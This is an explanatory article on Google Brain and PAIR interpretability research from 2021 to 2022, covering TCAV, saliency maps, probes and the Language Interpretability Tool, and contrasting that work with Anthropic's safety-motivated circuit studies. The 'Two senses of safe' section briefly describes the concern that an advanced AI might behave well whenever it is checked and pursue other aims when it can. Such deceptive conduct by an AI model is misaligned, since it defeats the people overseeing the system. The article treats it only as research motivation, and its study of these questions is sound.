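# Google Brain and PAIR interpretability research, 2021 to 2022, and its contrast with safety-motivated work

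## Google's interpretability researchers and the terms of the debate

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Instead, a training procedure uses many examples to adjust the network's internal numbers, often millions and sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are mostly right. The engineers end up with a working program that they cannot read.

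In 2021 and 2022, researchers worked on interpretability for quite different reasons. At Google, researchers in Google Brain and PAIR (People + AI Research) built ways to explain models to the developers, doctors and other users who had to work with them, often to find unfair bias. At Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, researchers began to reverse-engineer language models, the networks that predict and write text, because they feared that advanced AI might be dangerous in ways its behaviour would not show. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, studied what its AlphaZero program had learned about chess. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, traced how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

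Calling Anthropic's interpretability work "safety" and Google's "non-safety" depends on a particular meaning of "safety", a word Google's researchers also used.

### PAIR inside Google Brain

PAIR grew out of data visualization. Martin Wattenberg trained as a mathematician and Fernanda Viégas as a graphic designer, and in 2010 they were running a new visualization studio from Viégas's living room when Google called, wanting to hire them. Viégas told Reeve, in *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, that they thought they had found their first big client. After working with many Google teams for some years, they joined Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team, where their Big Picture group turned to machine learning. Google lists among Big Picture's projects a neural network that anyone can run in a web browser and SmoothGrad, a method for drawing cleaner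 maps of which pixels influenced a model.

Wattenberg and Viégas announced PAIR on 10 July 2017. They wrote in *PAIR* (2017) that its subject was the "human side" of AI, and they divided the research by who would need it: engineers and researchers, experts in other fields such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users. The same day they released Facets, two tools that let engineers look through a model's training data.

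Viegas and Wattenberg (2021), in *Data visualization and designing AI*, showed an audience of data analysts how Facets could help find errors in a dataset. They loaded CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and looked for pictures labelled "cat" that a classifier was very sure were not cats. One was a frog, so the classifier was right and the human label was wrong. Their motto for engineers was to debug the data before the program. Interpretability was one part of PAIR's wider programme. Much of PAIR's work, like Facets, helped people see what data had gone into a model or how well the model did for different groups, and needed no access to the inside of the network.

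The group's boundaries were loosely defined from the start. 9to5Google reported at the launch that PAIR was part of the Google Brain team and had 12 full-time staff, but that its remit covered the whole company. Viégas called it a "cross-Google initiative". PAIR also had a third founder, the user experience researcher Jess Holbrook, whom Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI* lists alongside Wattenberg and Viégas.

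James Wexler and Ian Tenney led the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), PAIR's main tool for language models, and share first authorship of its paper, *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020). Both count as PAIR members. The speaker biography for Wexler's talk *The Language Interpretability Tool* describes him as a staff software engineer on the PAIR team who had also built Facets. Tenney's page, *Ian Tenney*, also lists PAIR as his team, but it dates from after PAIR moved into Google DeepMind, and the 2020 paper lists only "Google Research" for all its authors. Their co-author Emily Reif was also a PAIR engineer, according to her Google profile, *Emily Reif*.

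Been Kim appears to have been a Brain researcher who worked with members of PAIR, though her work could easily suggest that she belonged to PAIR herself. Her best-known method, TCAV, measures whether a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, pushes a classifier towards a given answer. Wattenberg, Viégas and Wexler all helped to write the paper that introduced it, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. She also tested other people's explanation methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which she wrote in 2018 with Julius Adebayo and others, found that some popular methods gave results that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. This work is close to PAIR's mission, but Google Research's profile page, *Been Kim*, describes her as "a research scientist at Brain" and lists no role in PAIR. Her conference slides, Kim's *Interpretability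 beyond feature attribution*, do not distinguish the two groups. They list all her co-authors, including PAIR's founders, as "@ Brain", which was accurate while PAIR was part of Brain.

In November 2020 Harvard announced that it was hiring PAIR's founders as professors, Wattenberg from the autumn of 2021 and Viégas from the spring of 2022. They planned to give up day-to-day management of PAIR but continue setting its strategic direction, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. By May 2023 Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry were leading the group, and it had moved within the company. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Dixon and Terry (2023) described PAIR as part of a team for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology within Google Research. They wrote this about four weeks after Google announced that it would merge Brain with DeepMind,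 so PAIR did not immediately follow Brain into the new laboratory.

Anthropic's first papers on transformer circuits appeared midway through this period. A transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models, and a circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together perform an identifiable computation.

| Date | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Wattenberg and Viégas announce PAIR and release Facets | |
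| Late 2017 | Kim and colleagues circulate the TCAV paper, which they present at a major conference in 2018 | |
| August 2020 | Tenney and colleagues publish the LIT paper | |
| 2021 | Wattenberg takes up his Harvard post in the autumn | Former OpenAI staff found the company; in December its researchers publish their first transformer circuits paper |
| 2022 | Viégas takes up her Harvard post in the spring; Kim gives a keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | Further transformer circuits papers follow |
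| April 2023 | Google announces the merger of Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind | |
| May 2023 | Dixon and Terry place PAIR within Google Research | |

### Inside an image classifier

Both programmes share a small technical vocabulary, and a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "zebra" is enough to introduce most of it.

The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Viegas and Wattenberg explained this with 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value from 0 for black to 1 for white, and putting these values in a row turns the image into a list of 784 numbers. Such a list is a vector, which one can think of as a point in a space with 784 dimensions.

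The network processes this vector in stages. Each stage is a **layer**, a collection of simple units. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that training has set, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total (a common rule is to replace any negative total with zero). The number that comes out is the unit's **activation**. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, a layer $l$ with $m$ units is a function

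$$f_l : \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$$

that turns an input of $n$ numbers into $m$ activations. These $m$ numbers are again a vector, so every photograph also has a position in the space of each layer. At the end the network gives one score for each class. If all has gone well, a photograph of a zebra gets its highest score for "zebra".

A **gradient** measures how much a score changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly. Suppose that brightening a single pixel by 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.002. The gradient for that pixel is then about 0.2. Written out, it is

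$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ for class $k$ and $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$. Training uses gradients too, but there the numbers that change are the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the picture varies.

A **saliency map** is a picture meant to show how much each pixel influenced a model's output. A basic one shows the gradient for every pixel, with large values bright and small ones dark. For a zebra, one would hope to see bright stripes and dark grass. SmoothGrad is one of many methods for making these maps.

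The gradient only covers small changes to one particular picture. If a photograph has far more stripe in it than the network needs, a slight change to any one stripe may barely affect the score, and the map may be dark exactly where the evidence lies. Kim and colleagues had a different complaint, which was that the maps don't directly show how important a feature is to a whole class. If the ears are bright in the map of one cat photograph and dim in another, a person who wants to know how important ears are to the class "cat" has to go through the maps picture by picture and form an impression. The method can't measure the importance of ears directly because it deals only in pixels.

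### The same terms in a language model

A language model turns text into numbers by splitting it into words or pieces of words and giving each a vector, called an embedding. Training tends to place related words near each other. Viegas and Wattenberg mapped one set of embeddings and found one cluster of first names and another of musical words, including "guitar" and "quartet". The model's layers then revise each word's vector based on the surrounding words.

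Tenney and colleagues gave an example with BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words and was then trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model correctly classified one review in their data, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," as negative. Gradients can be computed for text because the numbers in a word's embedding can change by small amounts, even though the word itself can't. A saliency map for text combines the gradients for all the numbers in a word's embedding into one value and colours the word accordingly. Here the maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate".

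Saliency maps relate a model's input to its output, while a **probe** examines the activations in between. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer, and labels the sentences for a property of interest, such as whether a certain word is the subject of its verb. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations alone, leaving the language model unchanged. If the classifier does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the property in an easily readable form. Tenney did this kind of work before LIT, including a 2019 paper on probing word representations for sentence structure.

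A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not whether the model uses it. The activations of a zebra classifier might well reveal whether a photograph was taken at noon, even if the zebra score does not depend on it. TCAV is partly a response to this limitation. It trains a classifier on activations, as a probe does, and then uses gradients to test whether the concept affects the score.

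### Two senses of "safe"

A doctor who uses a model to grade diabetic eye disease needs to know when to overrule it. She can safely rely on it if it is accurate and works about equally well for different groups of patients, and if she can tell a sound result from a doubtful one. Viégas described her job in these terms when she told Google she wanted people to have "the right level of trust" in AI systems.

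Google's researchers did call some of this safety. DISSECT, a 2022 paper on image classifiers that Google Research lists among Kim's publications, gives "improving safety" in its abstract as a reason to explain models, along with finding hidden biases and evaluating fairness. Another of her 2022 papers, on agents that play games together, mentions "safe deployment". Dixon and Terry used the word "safety" for filters that block harassment and toxic language. These are different problems, but each passage concerns a system that people already use or are about to use, and none mentions an AI whose aims differ from its makers'.

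For people who worry about severe harm from advanced AI, "safety" concerns the possibility that a capable system will behave well whenever anyone is checking and pursue something else when it has the chance. Watching its behaviour would not settle the matter, because a trustworthy system and a deceptive one would both behave well under test. This is a large part of why they want to read the computation itself.

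A system can be safe in either sense without being safe in the other. A bank's loan model that turns down reliable borrowers from one group is unsafe for those borrowers to depend on, but it poses no threat of catastrophe. A future assistant might be accurate, fair and pleasant to use, and give explanations that satisfy every customer, yet still be dangerous in the way that Anthropic's researchers feared.

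Calling the Google work "non-safety" means only that the researchers gave reasons for it other than preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The term is not a judgement of the work's quality or of whether people concerned with safety could use it.

Even as a description of motive, the contrast needs some care, because the vocabularies overlap. Kim's slides say that responsible use of machine learning requires that "our values are aligned", a phrase that could also come from a talk on the dangers of superintelligence. The paper behind the slides applies the idea to biases in image classifiers and to the diagnosis of eye disease. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Been Kim Is Building a Translator for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she raised the danger that people would give up on AI, which is nearly the reverse of AI escaping control. If researchers failed to make AI interpretable,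 she said, "We might just drop it." Wattenberg had a further reason for studying interpretability that has little to do with safety in either sense. He told Harvard SEAS that how a new deep-learning system works is often a mystery, and that this is "a very basic scientific problem", interesting for its own sake.

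## Testing a network for concepts that people choose

Neither a probe nor a saliency map directly shows whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" in general. Kim and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between two vector spaces. A network's states lie in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in concepts such as "striped" or "curly". On this view, interpreting a network means finding a function that translates from its space to ours. They kept the function linear and didn't expect it to cover every concept a person might have.

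Their method is called TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. They wanted people with little or no training in machine learning to be able to test any concept they chose, including ones nobody had thought of when the network was trained. The method also had to work on a finished network without changing it, and to give one number for a whole class. These aims explain most of the design and some of its faults.

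### Turning examples into a direction

A person defines a concept by collecting pictures of it. For "striped", they collect photographs of striped objects and a second set of random photographs. The pictures can come from anywhere, and for some concepts Kim and colleagues took 30 from an image search engine.

The person then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which makes each picture a point in that layer's space. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the striped points from the random ones. The boundary between the two groups is a flat surface called a hyperplane, which would be a straight line if the layer had only two units. The **concept activation vector** (CAV) is the arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the side with the concept. Kim and colleagues write it $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$ and give it a length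 of 1.

So far this is just a probe. The classifier's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on roughly shows where in the network a concept becomes readable. In the networks that Kim and colleagues studied, colours were easy to read at every layer, while objects and people became easier to read in the later layers.

They also checked by eye whether the CAVs represented the intended concepts. They made a CAV for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to the CAV were all pinstripes, which they linked to the suits and ties a CEO might wear. This is reassuring because the CAV had captured something about CEOs, but it is also a warning because part of what it captured was clothing.

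### From a direction to a score

The step that separates TCAV from a probe is to measure what happens to the class score when the activations move a little way along the arrow. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of layer $l$ into a score for class $k$. The **conceptual sensitivity** of an input $x$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

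$\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If $S$ is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that picture.

The **TCAV score** is the share of the class's inputs for which $S$ is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in class } k \text{ with } S > 0}{\text{number of inputs in class } k}$$

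Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and there are five photographs of zebras.

| Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The photograph with a sensitivity of 0.04 counts as much as the one with 0.8, even though its effect is twenty times smaller. Kim and colleagues wrote that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account, but they preferred the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to understand. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore means that stripes push in the same direction for most zebras, though perhaps only slightly.

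Because TCAV relies on gradients, it also shares the saliency maps' limitation to very small changes.

### Ruling out meaningless concepts

Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a CAV with a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time. The scores for a meaningful concept should be similar across runs.

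They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. A score of 0.5 is what one would expect if the concept raised the class score as often as it lowered it. Because they were testing more than one hypothesis, they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests, so that with two tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. They reported only the CAVs that passed. The test removed "dotted", for example, which had scored high for zebras in one middle layer of a classifier.

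The test checks whether a concept's scores differ consistently from 0.5, so a weak effect can pass it. If the scores average 0.52 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about four and a half standard errors from 0.5. This is very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference is so small that it hardly matters.

Another problem is that CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are likely to point in similar directions, since both sets of pictures show hair. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed **relative CAVs**, which replace the random pictures with pictures of the alternatives. To get a relative CAV for stripes, one trains the classifier to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. The CAV then represents what distinguishes stripes from those other textures. Many of their experiments used relative CAVs, so the scores depend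 on which alternatives they picked.

### Gender, race and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. Some of the results were as hoped, with red mattering to the class "fire engine", stripes to "zebra", and Siberian huskies to "dogsled".

They also tested gender and race, which were not among the classes the networks had been trained to recognize. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", the scores confirmed an association with one racial group that other researchers had noticed by looking at examples. The race concept had a stronger effect in the layers closest to the final prediction, while textures such as stripes had their effect in earlier layers.

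In another case, Google engineers had previously found that pictures generated to strongly activate a network's dumbbell unit included an arm holding the weight. With just 30 pictures for each concept, TCAV gave "arms" a higher score for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. The network had apparently learned that arms are part of what a dumbbell looks like.

These findings are the best argument for letting people choose the concepts. Nobody labelled the training pictures by race or gender, and a map of bright pixels over an apron would not have shown a link to either. But TCAV can only confirm or dismiss biases that someone already suspects.

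### A test with captions

An explanation of a network is hard to check, because we would not need it if we already knew what the network was doing. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they roughly knew the answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They kept every caption correct in one version of the data and replaced some with random words in the others, so a picture of a cab might be captioned "rabbit". At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. They trained four networks at different noise levels.

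A network trained on these captioned pictures could classify a cab by its looks or by reading the word "cab". To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had been using the image. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, even the one trained with captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, the results varied, and the networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate on pictures without captions.

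TCAV scores for an "image" concept and a "caption" concept followed this pattern closely. The ground truth, which the paper calls "approximated", is inexact because a network that can manage without captions may still use them when they are there.

Next, they asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to work out the same thing from saliency maps. They made the maps with two methods, including SmoothGrad, which Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg had helped develop. Each worker did six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

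Workers using the maps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other kind did not, so a user could not have known which to believe.

This is strong evidence that these maps were a poor guide for this question, and it fits with the sanity checks that Adebayo, Kim and others ran at about the same time. It's weaker evidence that TCAV is better for people, because the workers never saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared the scores with the ground truth themselves. A fairer test would have been to give a second group of workers the scores and ask them the same questions. The task also suited TCAV, since there were only two candidate concepts and the researchers knew both in advance.

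### Grading eye disease

The medical experiment used a network that takes photographs of the retina and grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable condition that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4. Doctors grade it by looking for particular signs, such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment, and different signs are prominent at different grades. TCAV suits this task because these signs are concepts that doctors already use.

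For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs a doctor would look for and low for one irrelevant to the diagnosis. For grade 1, the mild form, the network differed from the doctors. HMA, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, had a fairly high score. Kim and colleagues noted that the network often graded mild cases as grade 2. When they discussed this with a medical expert, she said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

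The researchers had hoped for this kind of reaction. A doctor had made a specific criticism of the model in her own terms, without needing to understand gradients. But she was only one expert, and TCAV gave her no way to make the change. The TCAV result suggests that the network confused the signs of neighbouring grades, but it doesn't fully explain the error. A high score for HMA at grade 1 means that more HMA raises the network's score for grade 1. On its own, that would make the network more likely to lower eyes with HMA to grade 1, but it wouldn't lead the network to raise mild cases to grade 2.

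### How the examples shape the result

TCAV defines a concept only by a set of pictures, so a different set gives a different concept. The choice of random pictures also affects the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another with the same network and concept, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

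They worked out that the variance of the CAV itself falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, so ten times as many pictures cut it to a tenth. They confirmed this on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text. In most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score didn't fall in the same way, although one would expect it to.

This happens because the score counts only the sign of each input's estimated sensitivity. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is zero. One run may estimate it at 0.01, which counts fully toward the concept, and the next at −0.01, which doesn't count at all. With many more pictures, the estimates might shrink to 0.001 and −0.001, but the sign still flips. If a class has many inputs like this, the score keeps varying between runs however accurately one measures the CAV.

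Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed supply of random pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. If the arrow itself needs to be stable, for instance because someone plans to add it to a model's activations to change its behaviour, they recommend a single run with as many pictures as possible. They also suggest replacing the trained classifier with a simpler calculation, the "difference of means", which subtracts the average activation of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures. This method was at least as stable for the same computing time.

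Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, agree about the cause but disagree about the cure. They keep all the pictures together in one CAV and make the vote itself gradual. In place of counting each input as 0 or 1, they count it as

$$\Phi(\alpha S)$$

where $\Phi$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when $S$ is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. (The curve is the cumulative normal distribution. With a very large $\alpha$, it gives back the original TCAV score.) If we set $\alpha$ to 5 in the example of the five zebras, the photograph with a sensitivity of 0.04 counts as 0.58 of a vote, the one with 0.8 still counts as practically a whole vote, and the score drops from 0.8 to about 0.75.

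For practical use, they suggest dividing each sensitivity by its estimated uncertainty. Each vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They prove that, if the errors are normally distributed, a suitable steepness gives the same average as the multi-run method with no more variance.

The gradual vote addresses the instability well, but it only partly addresses the complaint that a sensitivity of 0.04 counts as much as one of 0.8, at least in the version based on uncertainty. With enough pictures, a researcher can be nearly certain that a true sensitivity of 0.04 is above zero, and it then counts as almost a full vote again. People who care about the size of an effect still have to look at the sensitivities themselves.

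None of this helps if the pictures are poorly chosen. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically how much a CAV depends on the distribution of the non-concept examples, which they call "rather arbitrary". They also found that two recent ways of computing CAVs, PatternCAV (the difference of means) and FastCAV, produce vectors that differ only in length. The TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so it is the same with either method, but it can change if different random pictures are used.

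*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with an example from skin cancer. The researchers trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for. When they used random pictures as the contrast, the classifiers for these signs were only 50 to 65% accurate, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when they used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then more similar to the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", than to that of any other concept. The researchers suspected that this was because both CAVs had used the same contrast pictures.

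They concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores for the medical signs. This is worrying because the scores looked fine. Many agreed across layers, and irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. A user who looked only at the scores would have believed that the network used the signs as a doctor would.

### Concepts that come together

A CAV's label is the name a person gave to the pictures, but the vector may represent more than the named concept. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a dataset of simple computer-generated shapes in which they controlled how often properties appeared together. Colours and shapes were independent in one version, while in another the only red shapes were triangles.

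They then looked at the class "striped triangles". Colour is irrelevant to this class, so "red" should get a low or insignificant score. It did in the version with independent colours, but it got a high score in the version where only triangles were red. Yet the network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it was probably not using red. The score was high because the CAV for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle".

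The same worry applies to the apron result. If the photographs used for "female" also contained more kitchens, or more of a certain kind of clothing, those things may explain some of the score. Kim and colleagues did not show that this happened, and it is entirely believable that women and aprons were associated in the training pictures. But without further checks, a high TCAV score for gender doesn't settle whether gender itself affects the prediction.

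Nicolson and colleagues advise users to measure how similar their CAVs are to each other and compare the results with what they know about the concepts. Relative CAVs can also help if the user has thought of the right alternative. When two concepts always appear together in the training data, there may be no separate directions to find. In a third version of Elements, where red and triangle never appeared apart, the CAVs for red and triangle were nearly as similar as CAVs trained repeatedly for a single concept.

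A CAV can also encode where a concept appears in the picture. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the right, the CAV may represent "stripes on the right". Nicolson and colleagues used this to test whether a network's use of a concept depended on where the concept appeared. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of a picture, and found that "stripes on the left" scored high for this class while "stripes on the right" often scored no better than random CAVs.

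### Disagreement between layers

A person who uses TCAV has to choose a layer, and the result can depend on which one they choose. In one of the Elements networks, Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". One layer's score suggested that crosses made the network more likely to predict the class, and the next layer's score suggested the opposite. The classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer, so poor CAVs did not cause the disagreement.

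To find out how common this is, they gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of neutral and 0 if they split evenly. They defined neutral as the average score of CAVs made from random pictures, whereas Kim and colleagues had used a fixed 0.5. The average consistency was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ImageNet. But 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

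They also proved that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect on the network only under very special mathematical conditions, which a real network is unlikely to meet. Better training of the CAVs therefore wouldn't remove the disagreement. They think that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and that each layer's score comes from a slightly different test. They recommend making CAVs for several layers, which reveals the conflict but leaves the user to decide how to interpret it. In their melanoma network, for example, the concept "ruler" came out as positive in one layer and negative in another, with CAVs of almost equal accuracy.

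### Concepts that are not directions

TCAV assumes that a concept is a direction in a layer's space. If pictures of one kind of stripe lie on the left of that space and pictures of another kind lie on the right, with the random pictures in between, no flat boundary can separate the striped pictures from the rest. The classifier will do badly, and a user may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent stripes.

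Wenkmann and Garreau describe two attempts to relax the assumption. Concept Activation Regions (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represent a concept as a region with a curved boundary, and Concept Gradient (Bai and others, 2023) uses non-linear functions. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time for Concept Activation Regions grows with the square of the number of random examples, but only in proportion to that number for ordinary CAVs. A single arrow per concept is also easier to understand, compare and reuse. CAVs remain popular, and researchers still build on them.

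### Building concepts in, and finding them automatically

TCAV examines a network that somebody has already trained. Pang Wei Koh and others, with Kim among them, took a different route in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and made the network use human concepts from the start. One part of the model, $g$, turns an X-ray into values for concepts such as "bone spurs", and a second part, $f$, turns those values into a grade for the severity of arthritis:

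$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The prediction can depend on the X-ray only through the concepts, so if the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that value and get a new grade. The doctor in the eye disease experiment had wanted to do roughly this. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

Concept bottleneck models require someone to label the training pictures for every concept as well as for the final answer. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of the field, lists this as one of the main limitations, since such labels may not exist. The labelled values may also not mean what their names suggest. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reported that the concepts in these models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For instance, a model might predict "bone spurs" from some other part of the X-ray. But the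 evidence came from post hoc interpretability methods, which have reliability problems.

In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues had already suggested finding concepts automatically as another extension for future work. (In the same passage they suggested that people might learn from networks with superhuman abilities, an idea that the AlphaZero studies later pursued.) In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani, Wexler, James Zou and Kim published such a method, ACE, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It finds candidate concepts without human labels and then scores them as TCAV does, so people don't have to guess beforehand which concepts a network might use.

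*ConEx* (2026) continues this work with a system that discovers concepts for each class, computes a CAV for each concept by the difference of means, and uses the CAVs to draw saliency maps. It contrasts each concept with image regions that contain the other concepts, much as relative CAVs do, so it doesn't need random pictures. One disadvantage of automatic discovery is that someone has to look at the examples the algorithm has grouped and decide what they have in common, whereas a TCAV user already knows what the concept is supposed to be.

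## The Language Interpretability Tool

TCAV suits a person who already has a concept to test. A developer whose language model makes odd mistakes may not have one, and may need to try several methods to find out what is wrong. Wexler and Tenney wrote in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2020) that there is no "silver bullet" for this work, and that each technique often needed its own software. Tenney and colleagues reported that adapting a method from someone else's research code could take days. LIT, which PAIR built with Google's Language team, puts many of these techniques in one browser window.

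### Looking at a model through a browser

The user first loads a model and a set of examples, such as film reviews with their correct labels. At its simplest, LIT is a demo page where the user types a sentence, presses a button and sees the prediction. The rest of the interface consists of modules, panels that each do one job. The main modules require different things from the model.

| Module | What a person can do with it | What the model must supply |
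|---|---|---|
| Data table and editor | Search, sort and change the examples | Nothing |
| Metrics | See accuracy and other scores for all the examples or any group of them | Predictions |
| Embeddings | See the examples as a cloud of points in three dimensions and look for clusters | A vector for each example |
| Saliency maps | See which words influenced a prediction | Gradients for some methods, only predictions for others |
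| Attention | See how strongly the model draws on each word when it revises the vectors of the others | Attention weights |
| Counterfactual generator | Make altered copies of examples | Nothing for simple word swaps, gradients for some methods |

LIME is one of the saliency methods that need only predictions. It removes words from a sentence in many combinations and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction.

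The modules are linked, so when a user selects a cluster in the embeddings, the metrics table recalculates the scores for those examples alone. Users can also compare two models or two examples side by side.

A counterfactual is an input altered in one respect to see whether the output changes. LIT users can write their own or use a generator. One generator replaces a chosen word throughout the dataset, for example "great" with "terrible". Another translates a sentence into a second language and back to get a paraphrase. Swapping "great" for "terrible" may well reverse the correct label, so users can fix labels by hand before adding the new examples to the dataset.

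### How LIT fits different models

LIT consists of a Python server, which holds the models and data, and a web page, which displays the results. The server caches predictions so that a large model doesn't have to run again at every click.

Language models differ in their inputs and outputs. For example, one sorts reviews into two classes while another writes summaries. To avoid writing a version of LIT for each model, Tenney and colleagues required every model and dataset to come with a **spec**, a short list of its fields and their types.

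Their example is textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given the premise "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis "The dog is running", the right label is "contradiction". With the three usual labels filled in, their specs look like this:

```
dataset   premise:     TextSegment()
          hypothesis:  TextSegment()
          label:       MulticlassLabel(vocab=LABELS)

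input     premise:     TextSegment()
          hypothesis:  TextSegment()

output    probas:      MulticlassPreds(vocab=LABELS, parent="label")

LABELS = ["entailment", "neutral", "contradiction"]
```

The user also writes a function, `predict()`, that takes examples and returns the output fields. To calculate accuracy, LIT's metrics component searches the output spec for a field of type `MulticlassPreds`, which holds one probability per class. The field's `vocab` entry lists the class names, so the component can turn the highest probability into a predicted label. The `parent` entry names the dataset field that contains the correct answer, and the component compares the predicted label with that answer.

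The Language Interpretability Tool does not depend on a network's internals. The model can be in TensorFlow, PyTorch or C++, or on a remote server, as long as Python code can send it text and return the result. If the user adds a field for embeddings to the output spec, the embeddings module appears in the browser.

The disadvantage of this design is that LIT cannot show a model's internal numbers unless the user's code extracts them. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that directly manipulating parts of a model takes more code in LIT than in tools tied to one framework.

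### Fifty-six sentences with "not"

In the first case study, the researchers tested how well the BERT film-review classifier handled negation. They searched the data table for "not" and found 56 sentences. To their surprise, the metrics table showed that the model had classified all 56 correctly.

A model can still get a perfect score by using a shortcut, such as treating "not" as a sign of a bad review whatever comes after it. Tenney and colleagues therefore went back to the review whose saliency map had highlighted "not" and "ultimate", and changed those words.

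| Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | negative |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | strongly positive |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | mildly positive |

The last sentence is the best test. A model that merely counted "not" and "worst" as bad signs would have called it negative.

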